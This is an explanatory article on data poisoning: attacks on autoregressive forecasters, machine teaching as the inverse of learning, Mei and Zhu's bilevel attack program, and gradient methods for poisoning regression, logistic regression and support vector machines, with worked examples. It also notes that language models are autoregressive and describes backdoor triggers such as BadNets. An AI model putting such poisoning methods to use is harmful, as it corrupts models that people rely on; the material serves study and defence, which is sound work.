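# Data Poisoning of Autoregressive Models and Optimal Training-Set Attacks Found by Machine Teaching

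## Sequence models, learners and what an attacker can change

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning system's training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker's purpose. Systems are vulnerable because they take in data that their owners did not produce and often cannot check, such as e-mails from strangers, company accounts, website visits and text from the open internet. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, traces this weakness to the assumption that training data are representative of what the model will process later, which a poisoner deliberately makes false.

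Much of the research on data poisoning concerns classifiers, such as spam filters. Less of it concerns autoregressive models, which predict the next value of a sequence from the values before it. Analysts use these models to forecast prices, profits, web traffic and electricity demand, and the language models behind chatbots are also autoregressive. An attacker with limited means wants the largest effect from the smallest change to the data, so choosing what to change is an optimization problem.

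### Learners

A learning algorithm, or learner, is a function that takes a training set and returns a model. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write A for the learner, D for the training set and A(D) for the model. Their simplest example is a straight line through the origin, y = θx, fitted to a single data point. If that point is x = 1, y = 2, ordinary least squares, which minimizes squared error, gives θ = 2. Ridge regression adds a penalty λθ² that discourages large weights and gives θ = xy/(x² + λ), which is 1 when λ = 1. Because the same data can produce different models, an attacker who wants a particular model has to know or guess the learner. Machine teaching starts from this observation and designs a training set that makes a known learner produce a chosen model.

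In practice, learners usually center, rescale or rearrange the data before fitting a model. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, therefore treat the learner as a transformation followed by a fitting step. They argue that a realistic attacker can change only the raw data and must work out how the transformation will affect any change.

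### Autoregressive models and recursive forecasts

An autoregressive model of order d, or AR(d), predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last d values:

x(t) = α + θ₁·x(t−1) + θ₂·x(t−2) + … + θ_d·x(t−d)

The model consists of the weights θ₁ to θ_d and the constant α. A learner typically estimates them by regressing each value in a historical series on the d values before it.

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, use a one-week example with d = 2, no constant, and weights 0.5 and −0.6. Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2. The forecaster, whom they call Bob, wants the next three days:

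- Wednesday: 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4
- Thursday: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1
- Friday: 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

Thursday's calculation uses Wednesday's forecast as if it were an observation, and Friday's uses two forecasts and no observations. This is a recursive forecast. It lets a model that predicts one step ahead forecast as far into the future as Bob likes, but it also carries any error forward. If somebody had falsely reported Tuesday's value as 3, the forecasts would have been 0.9, −1.35 and −1.215. The false value raises Wednesday's forecast and lowers the other two without changing the model's weights.

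How long such a disturbance lasts depends on the weights. Forecasters commonly use only weakly stationary models, whose average and covariances do not change over time. For an AR(d) model, this means every root of the polynomial z^d − θ₁z^(d−1) − … − θ_d lies inside the unit circle. In the one-week model, both roots have magnitude √0.6, about 0.77, so the effect of a false value fades as it swings up and down.

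A language model is autoregressive in the same sense. It takes the tokens so far (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats this loop as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The state is the whole content of the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. *Context-Aware Regularization with Markovian Integration for Attention-Based Nucleotide Analysis* (2025) gives the same description and adds that a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens yield on the order of T^K states, with the model acting as a K-th order chain. K corresponds to d in AR(d).

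In other respects, language models differ from linear forecasters. They use a neural network with many parameters instead of a weighted sum, and they output a probability distribution over discrete symbols instead of a number. An attacker can raise a sales figure by a third of a percent but cannot change a word by a small amount, and much of the exact mathematics for linear forecasters depends on being able to make small changes.

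### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker who cannot change the code can still tamper with three things: the data the learner trains on, the recent values the trained model takes as input, and the real-world process that generates the values.

In an example from the 2019 paper by Alfeld and colleagues, the attacker can change the training data. Bob is negotiating to buy a company from Alice. He learns a time-series model from its past quarterly profits and uses it to forecast future profits. Alice wants a high price, so she shifts sales from one quarter to another, or schedules large purchases for quarters that already look poor. Later quarters then seem to show a recovery, which Bob's model projects into the future. She may be able to do this legally, for instance by channel stuffing (pushing more stock onto distributors than they need to book the sales early). Because the attack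 changes the model itself, its forecasts will remain skewed even when it is later given honest figures.

False web traffic is an example of an attack on a model's recent inputs. Bob has a trained model that forecasts the next few days of visits to a site from the last d days, and he uses the forecasts to decide where to place advertisements. Alice controls a botnet, a set of hijacked computers, which can add up to a fixed number of false visits a day but cannot remove genuine ones. Alfeld and colleagues described this case in 2016 as one of several in which an attacker steers a fixed forecaster. The model's weights never change, so once the false visits are more than d days old, they no longer affect Bob's forecasts.

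An attacker with access to the environment can change the quantity being measured, such as electricity use. The same 2016 paper imagines that Alice runs a paper mill and Bob forecasts electricity consumption. Alice can raise her consumption by turning on heaters or lower it by cutting paper production, and either costs her money. The meter readings stay accurate because her consumption really changes. *Microsoft Dodges $210,000 Fine By Wasting Millions Of Watts Of Electricity*, a Popular Science article, relays a New York Times account of a dispute between Microsoft and a small-town utility in Washington state. The utility had penalized Microsoft for overestimating its energy use. Microsoft reportedly ran huge heating units just to waste electricity and threatened to waste more unless the utility dropped the penalty. The case shows a large consumer changing its real demand because of a penalty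 tied to a forecast, although Microsoft was pressuring the utility rather than attacking a forecasting model.

*Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) formalizes this kind of access. It models an environment that changes over time, a forecaster who observes it and has a possibly inaccurate model of how it changes, and an attacker who adds a push u(t) to the random noise entering the environment at each step. In one example, the environment follows x(t+1) = 1 + 0.5x(t) plus noise, while the forecaster uses x(t+1) = 0.9 + 0.6x(t). A push that raises today's state by 1 raises the forecast for tomorrow by 0.6. It also raises the real value by 0.5 tomorrow and 0.25 the day after, even if the attacker does nothing more, whereas falsifying a recorded value would leave later real values unchanged.

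Chen and Zhu call an attack batch if the attacker acts once, however many data points that action alters, and sequential if the attacker acts repeatedly over time. In the 2016 paper, Alice sees all the relevant past values before she chooses her changes. This fits someone who misreports old figures but fits the paper mill poorly, because the mill has to decide on Monday's heaters before it knows Tuesday's demand. Alfeld and his co-authors leave the sequential case to future work and note that an attacker who must commit day by day can do no better than one who sees all the values first.

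### A misleading title

In the 2016 paper *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, "poisoning" means changing a forecaster's input. The paper contains no attack on training data, although its title suggests one. Its abstract describes a forecaster with a "fixed, known model" and an adversary, Alice, with limited influence over the initial values that go into it. The conclusion calls the model "fixed (presumably learned)".

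The 2016 paper's survey of earlier work divides attacks into those that poison a learner's training data and those that attack an already-learned model. The paper likens its own setting to a spammer who rewords a message until a finished filter lets it through, which places it among attacks on learned models. In 2019, its first author, Alfeld, and colleagues explicitly described it as a deployment-time attack on a fixed model, and contrasted it with the training-time attack in their new paper.

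A training-set attack, or data poisoning, changes the data a model learns from so that the learned model serves the attacker. A deployment-time attack changes the inputs to a model that has already been learned and stays fixed. Others call this a "test-time attack", including Zhu in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), who notes that the attacker does not modify the trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and reserves "poisoning" for the training stage.

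Whether falsifying data is a deployment-time attack or a training-set attack depends on how the victim uses the data. Suppose Alice falsifies last quarter's profits. If Bob enters them into a model he already has, she has carried out a deployment-time attack, but if he fits a new model to them, it is a training-set attack. A forecaster who refits a model every month on all the data collected so far will use the same false number in both ways, first as an input and later as a training example.

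### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the whole system. For NIST, this means the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. For Chen and Zhu, whose victim is a forecaster, it means the environment's rule and the forecasting model. A black-box attacker starts without this knowledge and has to infer what is needed from observation, or from queries if the system accepts them. A gray-box attacker knows only part of the system, for example that the victim uses ridge regression but not the value of λ.

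White-box assumptions look generous to the attacker, and NIST accepts that they are very strong. It justifies studying them as a test against the worst case. There is a further reason in the case of linear forecasters, which is that secrecy protects them poorly. Suppose Alice sees only Bob's three forecasts, 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model has order 2. Thursday's and Friday's forecasts give her two equations:

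0.4θ₁ + 2θ₂ = −1

−θ₁ + 0.4θ₂ = −0.74

The only solution is θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6. Together with Wednesday's forecast, these values imply that Monday's value was 1. A few published forecasts were therefore enough to give the attacker white-box knowledge of a black-box model, though a nonlinear model would be harder to recover.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack degrades a model's overall performance until the model is unusable. A targeted attack changes the model's predictions on only a few chosen cases. A backdoor attack uses poisoned data to give a model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor attack in 2017 with BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned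 any image with the patch to that class. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs, because someone has to put the trigger in the input.

These categories come from classification and fit forecasting loosely. Alfeld and colleagues (2016) distinguish attractive attacks, which pull a forecast towards a series the attacker has chosen, from repulsive attacks, which push it as far as possible from where it would have been. An attack meant to make the learner produce a particular model, the target model θ*, fits the categories no better. It may change every prediction, as an indiscriminate attack does, but the attacker chooses the direction of each change.

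### Early work

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) introduced the vocabulary on which most later taxonomies are based. They call an attack causative if it alters the training process by influencing the training data, and exploratory if it leaves training alone and probes the learner or analyses it offline. Attacks of either kind can be targeted or indiscriminate, which they treat as a spectrum, and can compromise integrity (harmful items pass as normal) or availability (so many errors that the system becomes unusable). They assume, as is standard practice in security, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

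The same paper works out an optimal causative attack on a deliberately naive learner. The learner detects anomalies by drawing a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data. It accepts points inside the sphere as normal and retrains on them. The attacker wants it to accept a particular target point outside the sphere. In each round, the attacker's best move is to place new data where the line from the mean to the target point crosses the sphere, because the learner would reject anything further out. Retraining then shifts the mean, and the sphere with it, toward the target point.

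If the attacker supplies all the data and has unlimited time, adding one point per round is optimal. The total shift after T rounds is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T radii, so eleven points move the sphere by three radii. If N clean points are in place before the attack, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points to shift the sphere by D radii. With 100 clean points, a shift of three radii would take more than 1,900. The sphere is a toy example, as its inventors say, and the bound still assumes that the attacker supplies every point after the first N. But the problem already has a known learner, a goal and a measure of effort to minimize.

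Barreno and colleagues trace the theory back to Kearns and Li, who proved in the early 1990s that a learner can in general keep its error below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For a 10% error, that is about 9% of the data. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Practical attacks needed much less data than the theoretical limit. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker sent spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail, so the filter learned to reject ordinary mail.

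By 2012, when Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacks through the training data were called "poisoning" as well as "causative" attacks. Researchers turned to attacks on forecasting later. In 2019 Chen and Zhu wrote that autoregressive models, despite their practical use, had not received the attention they deserved from researchers who study attacks on learning.

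## Machine teaching and the attack as an optimization problem

An attacker who wants a learner to produce a particular model must find training data that yields it. Machine teaching is the general version of this problem, and Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, presents it as the inverse of machine learning. A learner A maps a training set D to a model A(D). Given A and a target model θ*, the teacher looks for the best training set among all those for which A(D) = θ*.

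Zhu explains the idea with two characters, Tina the teacher and Steve the student. Tina knows θ* and how Steve learns, but she can influence him only through the examples she gives him. Usually many training sets would teach him θ*. If Steve fits a line through the origin by least squares, any single point on the line y = 2x except the origin teaches him a slope of 2. Tina therefore needs a way to rank the possible training sets. She usually prefers the smallest, although she can also penalize some examples more than others.

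### A small teaching set

Suppose Steve estimates a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) by computing the mean and covariance of his data. Zhu and colleagues point out that Tina can teach him any such distribution with d + 1 points at the corners of a d-dimensional tetrahedron around the target mean.

In one dimension, Tina needs two points. To teach a mean of 10 and a variance of 8, she gives Steve the numbers 8 and 12. Their average is 10. Steve estimates the variance by adding the squared deviations, 4 + 4, and dividing by the number of points minus one, which gives 8. In two dimensions, Tina uses the corners of a triangle, which she stretches until the covariance is right. Two points would not be enough because they lie on a line, and Steve would estimate zero variance perpendicular to that line.

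The two numbers do not look like a sample from a bell curve, but Steve computes the same formulas wherever his data come from. This is why teaching can take far fewer examples than ordinary learning. Zhu and colleagues compare the two on a learner that has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or around 10 if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

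Tina can teach this efficiently only if she knows how Steve learns. Under ridge regression with λ = 1, the point x = 1, y = 2 gives a slope of only 1, so Tina has to overshoot to teach Steve a slope of 2. She needs y = θ*x + λθ*/x, which is 4 here, and Steve then learns 4/(1 + 1) = 2. If Tina assumes λ = 1 but it is actually 2, the point x = 1, y = 4 gives a slope of 4/3. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who is unsure of λ cannot teach θ* exactly with any finite training set, though she may be able to narrow λ down by asking Steve for predictions between lessons.

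### From teacher to attacker

The theory behind these attacks was first developed to study teaching. In 1995 Goldman and Kearns published their work on the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples needed to single out one hypothesis for a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data. Most learners used in practice instead pick one model by optimization. Liu and Zhu's *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* later gave the first teaching dimensions for three such learners: ridge regression, logistic regression and support vector machines (classifiers that maximize the gap between two classes).

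*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) replaced the count of examples with a more flexible objective, the learner's loss plus the teacher's effort. Zhu also observed that the teacher might be an adversary, in which case the theory would measure how much harm the adversary could do. His slides for the 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence listed data poisoning as an open problem. At the same conference, *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) formulated the problem in general terms.

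In the poisoning version, Alice, the attacker, takes Tina's place as teacher, and Bob, the victim, takes Steve's as student. Bob doesn't know that anyone is teaching him, so he fits the poisoned data exactly as he would have fitted the clean data.

The main difference is that Tina starts with no data, while Alice starts with the clean data D0, which offsets her changes. Suppose Bob estimates a mean. Tina can teach him a mean of 1 with a single point at 1. If Bob already holds 100 points that average 0 and Alice can add only one more, she has to put it at 101. Alice also measures effort differently, mostly by how much she changes the data rather than by the size of the training set, because a large change may cost money or attract attention. She doesn't have to label examples truthfully, either. Zhu and colleagues distinguish honest teachers, who must label each example correctly, from lying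 teachers, who can use any label.

### The attacker's program

Mei and Zhu write the attack as follows:

minimize R_A(θ̂) + E_A(D, D0) over the allowed training sets D

subject to: θ̂ minimizes O_L(D, θ) over θ

The second line is Bob's learning algorithm. O_L is his objective, for example the squared error on the training set plus a ridge penalty, and θ̂ is the model he learns. Alice can affect θ̂ only by choosing D, which Bob then trains on.

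R_A is the attacker risk, which measures how far Bob's model is from what Alice wants. If she has a specific target model θ*, R_A can be the distance between θ̂ and θ*. If any model with a certain property will do, R_A can be zero for models with that property and infinite for all others.

The attacker effort, E_A, measures how large or difficult the change from D0 to D is. Alice prefers to keep it low, but the set of allowed training sets also places hard limits on her, such as altering at most twenty records or only one column of a table. Mei and Zhu assume that she knows Bob's learning algorithm completely, which they call a strong assumption but a reasonable place to start.

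A single data point is enough to see the two terms pull against each other. Bob has the point x = 1, y = 2 and fits a line through the origin by least squares, so his slope is 2. Alice wants a slope of 3 and can only add some amount δ to y. Bob will learn 2 + δ. If Alice measures her risk by the squared distance from 3 and her effort by ηδ², where η is the price she puts on changes, she minimizes

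(δ − 1)² + ηδ²

and the answer is δ = 1/(1 + η). With η = 1 she moves y by half a unit and settles for a slope of 2.5. With η = 0.01 she gets to 2.99. As η grows, the best attack shrinks towards nothing. In his 2013 paper Zhu found a sharper version of this for teachers who pay a fixed price per example: if the student's prior beliefs are firm enough, the best lesson is no lesson.

An attacker may prefer to limit one term and minimize the other. She can find the smallest change that brings the risk below a level ε, or the lowest risk she can reach within a budget B. Zhu and colleagues give both forms for teaching in general.

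### Why the problem is hard

The program is a bilevel optimization problem because one of its constraints is itself an optimization problem. In the example above, Alice could use the formula 2 + δ in place of Bob's training. For most learners no such formula exists, so Alice must train a model on a candidate training set to find out what effect it would have.

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple teaching problems contain two classic NP-hard problems, subset sum and set cover.

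The subset sum problem arises when Bob estimates a mean and Alice picks his training set from a fixed pool of numbers so that he learns exactly μ*. If she subtracts μ* from every number in the pool, she must find a non-empty selection that sums to zero, which is a standard form of the problem. Set cover arises when the learner keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data. Each example rules out some wrong hypotheses, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Trying every possibility is infeasible even at modest sizes, since there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 records out of 1,000.

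These statements describe the worst case, and both examples involve all-or-nothing choices. An attacker who can change numbers by small amounts often has a much easier problem. Mei and Zhu consider only such attackers and learners with a regular convex objective, which lets them use a gradient method. Linear regression with altered responses is even easier because the fitted weights are a linear function of the responses, so Alice can solve her problem analytically.

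### Hiding a warming trend

Lake Mendota lies beside Madison, Wisconsin. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), the time Madison's lakes spend under ice has fallen by a month or more, on average, since records began. Mei and Zhu used ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the number of days Mendota was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000 (101 values). The slope was −0.1, a loss of one frozen day every ten years.

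Their fictitious attacker wants to hide the warming by changing the counts, but not the years, so that the fitted line no longer slopes down. Her risk is zero if the slope is zero or positive and infinite otherwise, so she must find the least-effort change that raises the slope to zero. (Mei and Zhu derive their formulas for the opposite case, in which an attacker wants to lower a positive slope.) To raise the slope, she has to add frozen days to late years or remove them from early ones.

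How much each year counts follows from the least-squares formula. The average year is 1950, and the fitted slope is a weighted sum of the counts,

slope = Σ aᵢyᵢ, where aᵢ = (xᵢ − 1950)/85,850

Here xᵢ is the year, yᵢ is its count of frozen days, and 85,850 is the sum of all 101 years' squared distances from 1950. One extra frozen day in 2000 raises the slope by 50/85,850, or about 0.0006. An extra day in 1900 lowers it by the same amount, and an extra day in 1950 has no effect. If the attacker adds δᵢ to the count for year i, the slope rises by Σ aᵢδᵢ. She needs this sum to equal 0.1, and exceeding that would only require larger changes to the data.

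**Squared effort.** Suppose first that she measures effort by Σ δᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ aᵢδᵢ)² ≤ (Σ aᵢ²)(Σ δᵢ²)

The left-hand side has to be 0.1², and Σ aᵢ² is a fixed number, so Σ δᵢ² can't fall below 0.1²/Σ aᵢ². It reaches that minimum only if the changes are proportional to the weights:

δᵢ = 0.1 × aᵢ / Σ aⱼ²

Since Σ aⱼ² = 1/85,850, this simplifies to δᵢ = 0.1 × (xᵢ − 1950). The attack tilts the series about its midpoint, 1950. It lowers earlier counts and raises later ones by a tenth of a day for each year between them and 1950.

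**Absolute effort.** Now suppose that she measures effort by Σ |δᵢ|, the total number of days she moves. No year has a weight larger in size than 50/85,850, so

0.1 = Σ aᵢδᵢ ≤ (50/85,850) × Σ |δᵢ|

and the total can't be less than 0.1 × 85,850/50. She reaches this minimum by putting the entire change where the weight is largest. Mei and Zhu's attack changes only the last year and leaves the other hundred alone.

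The two answers differ so much because squared and absolute effort grow differently with the size of a change. Under squared effort, moving one count by two days takes four times as much effort as moving it by one, so the best attack spreads small changes over many years. Under absolute effort, each day of change takes the same effort, so the best attack concentrates the changes where they have the most effect. Statisticians often use absolute-value penalties to set most of a model's weights to exactly zero. Here the penalty applies to the changes to the data, so the attack leaves most years unchanged.

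### What the two attacks look like

Mei and Zhu plot the results but do not list the sizes of the changes, so the figures below are calculated from the published slope. That slope is given to only one decimal place, so its exact value could be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.15. The numbers of days could therefore be up to 50% higher or lower. The sums of squares are proportional to the square of the slope, so they could be from 0.25 to 2.25 times the figures shown.

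| Attack | Years changed | Largest change | Total days moved | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (least squared effort) | 100 | 5 days | 255 | 859 |
| One year (least absolute effort) | 1 | 172 days | 172 | about 29,500 |
| Step (smallest largest change) | 100 | 3.4 days | 337 | 1,133 |

The last row, which is not in Mei and Zhu's paper, shows the attack for an attacker who wants to keep her largest single change as small as possible. She subtracts 3.4 days from every year before 1950 and adds 3.4 days to every year after it. All three attacks give Bob a slope of zero, but each is best only by its own measure.

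Year-to-year variation in the weather hides the tilt. *History of Madison Lakes Ice Duration* (Knox, 1995) lists the lake's ice cover for each winter, and between 1900–01 and 1994–95 it ranged from 54 to 126 days. Three successive winters in the early 1980s had 96, 54 and 111 days, so nobody would notice a value that was five days off. The counts are whole numbers, but rounding the changes to whole days barely affects the attack. Rounding leaves the nine years from 1946 to 1954 unchanged, brings the total change to 260 days and still raises the slope by 0.102.

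More fundamentally, the tilt is hard to see because the changes themselves lie on a straight line, so Bob's fitted line shifts by the same amount as the data at every point. Before rounding, each point is as far from the new line as it was from the old one. Any test for points far from the fit will therefore give the same result on the poisoned data as on the clean data.

The one-year attack is implausible by comparison. The Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *Madison Lakes Ice Summary* (2023) lists the lake's two shortest ice seasons as 21 days in 2001–02 and 47 days in 1997–98, so the count for 2000 must have been at least 47. Adding 172 makes it at least 219 days, or more than seven months of ice. The longest season on record, in 1880–81, lasted 161 days. Bob's line moves up by less than seven days at that end, so the false point is about 165 days higher relative to the line than the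 true one was.

In theory, the attacker could instead change the count for 1900, which has as much influence on the slope as the count for 2000. Subtracting 172 days would take the same effort, but the lake had only 107 frozen days in the winter of 1900–01, and a negative count would be even harder to explain. She could also split the change, taking about 86 days off the first year and adding about 86 to the last. The total is still 172, so her effort function doesn't favor this option, although 21 days of ice in 1900–01 would look much less strange than 219 in 2000. Minimizing effort makes an attack inconspicuous only to the extent that the effort function reflects what a suspicious person would check.

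Which attack Bob detects depends on how he checks his data. If he plots it, he will catch the one-year attack and miss the tilt. If he instead compares ten randomly chosen years with the original records, he has only a 10% chance of picking the one false year, but he is certain to find a discrepancy if the attack was the rounded tilt, because it leaves only nine years correct.

The attacks also differ in how much they depend on knowing Bob's learner. Suppose that instead of least squares he uses the Theil–Sen estimator, which takes the median of the slopes between every pair of years. The one-year attack alters 100 of the 5,050 slopes, about 2%, so the median hardly moves. The tilt adds 0.1 to every slope, so Bob's estimate rises by the full 0.1 even though the attacker designed her changes for least squares. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts examine extreme data points most closely, which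 helps against an attacker who minimizes absolute effort but not one who minimizes squared effort.

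## Computing the attack when the learner has no closed-form solution

An attacker can use a formula to hide Lake Mendota's warming trend, but there is no such formula for attacking logistic regression or support vector machines. For these learners, Mei and Zhu use a single trained model to work out which way the attacker should move each number in the training set. Finding this out by changing one number at a time and retraining would take about 262,257 training runs for a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features each.

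### Replacing training with equations

Alice only needs to test whether a given model is the one Bob would end up with, so she doesn't have to imitate his training procedure. If his objective is smooth, convex and unconstrained, she can check whether its gradient is zero at that model, because the gradient of such a function is zero only where the function is minimized.

If the learner also has constraints, the KKT conditions provide the test. They assign a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint, and they require four things:

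- The gradient of the objective, plus the gradients of the constraints times their multipliers, is zero.
- The model satisfies all the constraints.
- No inequality has a negative multiplier.
- An inequality's multiplier is zero unless the model sits exactly at that limit.

If Bob's problem is convex and regular, a model satisfies these conditions exactly when it solves the problem. Alice can therefore replace the inner problem in her bilevel program with these conditions, which turns the program into a single-level constrained problem.

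Mei and Zhu collect the equalities among these conditions into one equation, f(D, θ) = 0, where θ now includes any multipliers. If Alice changes the data slightly, θ has to move just enough to bring f back to zero:

(∂f/∂D) dD + (∂f/∂θ) dθ = 0

dθ/dD = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂D)

The implicit function theorem guarantees that this derivative exists near the current solution if f is continuously differentiable and the matrix ∂f/∂θ is invertible. Alice can calculate both matrices on the right because she knows the formula for f and has the trained model.

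The attack is then a loop:

1. Train Bob's learner on the current data.
2. Compute dθ/dD. Multiply it by the derivative of the attacker risk with respect to θ, and add the derivative of the attacker effort. The result is the gradient of Alice's objective with respect to the data.
3. Move the data a small step against this gradient. If the step leaves the set of allowed training sets, replace the result with the nearest allowed one. This is the "projection" in projected gradient descent.
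4. Retrain and repeat until the objective stops falling.

(The published update rule adds the gradient instead of subtracting it. This must be a misprint, because Alice is minimizing.)

### An example with one weight

Suppose Bob fits y = wx to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) by ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Ridge regression does have a formula, which makes it possible to check the method. Setting the derivative of Bob's objective to zero and halving it gives

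f = w(x₁² + x₂² + 1) − (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) = 6w − 5 = 0

so w = 0.833. Alice can change only x₂, the second point's x-value. The two derivatives she needs are

∂f/∂w = x₁² + x₂² + 1 = 6

∂f/∂x₂ = 2x₂w − y₂ = 1.333

and so dw/dx₂ = −1.333/6 = −0.222. If she moves the point from 2 to 2.1, the weight should fall by 0.022, to 0.811. Retraining on the changed data gives 5.2/6.41, which is also 0.811.

The derivative is reliable only for small changes. For a move all the way to x₂ = 4, it predicts a weight of 0.389, but retraining gives 0.5, so Alice retrains after every step.

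Now suppose she wants a weight of 0.5 and measures her risk by ½(w − 0.5)². The gradient of the risk is 0.333 × (−0.222) = −0.074, and effort adds nothing to the gradient yet because she hasn't changed the data. With a step size of 1, she moves x₂ to 2.074, retrains and gets a weight of 0.817. If the penalty on effort is tiny, further steps move x₂ towards 4 and the weight towards 0.5.

### Logistic regression

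Logistic regression gives each item a score h = w·x + b and converts it to a probability with the function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). If the labels y are 1 and −1, the probability it assigns to item i's true label is pᵢ = σ(yᵢhᵢ). Bob minimizes

−Σ log pᵢ + (µ/2)‖w‖²

where µ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Leaving the constant b aside, his solution satisfies

f = µw − Σ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢxᵢ = 0

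Differentiating once more gives the matrix that Alice has to invert:

H = ∂f/∂w = µI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

This is the Hessian of Bob's objective, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the objective curves upwards around its minimum. It is always invertible, because the terms in the sum can't be negative and so vᵀHv is at least µ‖v‖² for any nonzero vector v. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) uses the same argument to prove that Bob's problem has exactly one solution.

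If Alice moves item i by a small vector δ, the weights change by

H⁻¹ [(1 − pᵢ) yᵢδ − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(w·δ) xᵢ]

The first term is the direct effect of moving the item. The second arises because moving the item also changes pᵢ, which changes how strongly the item affects the weights. Both contain the factor 1 − pᵢ, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. This factor is 0.01 for an email that a spam filter classifies correctly with 99% confidence, and 0.9 for one that it misclassifies with 90% confidence. Alice therefore has the most influence through the items that Bob's model classifies worst. A larger µ makes H larger, which makes the weights harder to change.

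The Hessian has one row and one column per weight, so for the emails it is only 57 by 57. Alice solves a single system of 57 equations and gets all 262,257 derivatives from it by multiplication. (A large neural network has too many weights for this, so attacks on neural networks rely on approximations.)

### Support vector machines

To place the boundary of a support vector machine, Bob minimizes

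½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The terms in the sum are the hinge loss. An item incurs none if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and its score is at least 1 in size, that is, on or beyond the margin. The KKT conditions give

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

where αᵢ is 0 for items beyond the margin, C for items that incur a loss, and between 0 and C for items exactly on the margin. Items with αᵢ above zero are the support vectors.

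Mei and Zhu differentiate this equation as if the αᵢ were constants. The matrix to invert is then the identity, and moving item i by δ changes w by αᵢyᵢδ. An item beyond the margin can't change the model unless Alice shifts it far enough to reach the margin.

The shortcut fails for items exactly on the margin, whose αᵢ change when the data do. Take a single item with x = 1 and y = 1, no constant b, and C = 10. Training gives w = 1, the smallest weight that puts the item on the margin, and α = 1. If the item moves to x = 1.1, a smaller weight is enough to reach the margin, so w falls to 0.909. The shortcut predicts that w will rise to 1.1. Retraining stops such errors from building up in the model, though an individual step may still go the wrong way.

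### Moving one point at a time

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had published an attack on support vector machines three years earlier, and their gradient includes the changes in αᵢ. They assume only that no item crosses the margin during a step. They can't easily tell how large a step can be before an item crosses, so they take many small steps of fixed length.

Their attacker adds an item instead of altering existing ones. She has no target model and tries to maximize the hinge loss on a validation set drawn from the same source as Bob's data. She copies an item from one class, gives it the other class's label, and then moves it in a direction that raises the loss, updating the support vector machine after every step. If the item starts too close to the region where its false label would be correct, it can drift beyond the margin, where its α is zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

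They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with 100 training images per run. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Much of the increase came from altering the image rather than from the false label alone. A 7 labeled "1", for example, gradually loses the bend in its lower half and looks more like a 1. Over repeated runs, the error rose steadily as they added more poisoned images, but it varied a good deal from run to run, which they attribute to the small data sets.

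Biggio and his co-authors added several images by optimizing them one after another. Mei and Zhu call this greedy because the attacker places each point without planning for the next. Their gradient method updates every item at once, which Biggio's team had listed as future work. Nobody has shown how much this improves the attack, though, because Mei and Zhu did not compare the two methods experimentally, and the two attackers have different goals.

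### Wine and spam

Mei and Zhu tested their support vector machine attack on 1,600 wines, each with 11 measured features and a quality score. They rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split the wines into two classes at a score of 5. The fictitious attacker wants alcohol to look like the only feature related to quality. She can change any feature of any wine but no labels, and she knows that Bob uses C = 1.

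The attacker first needs a target model. Mei and Zhu made one by relabelling each wine according to whether its alcohol content was above average and training a support vector machine on the result. As they expected, this model had a much larger weight on alcohol than on any other feature. The risk was half the squared distance between Bob's weights and the target model's weights, and the effort was 0.05 times the sum of the squared changes to the features.

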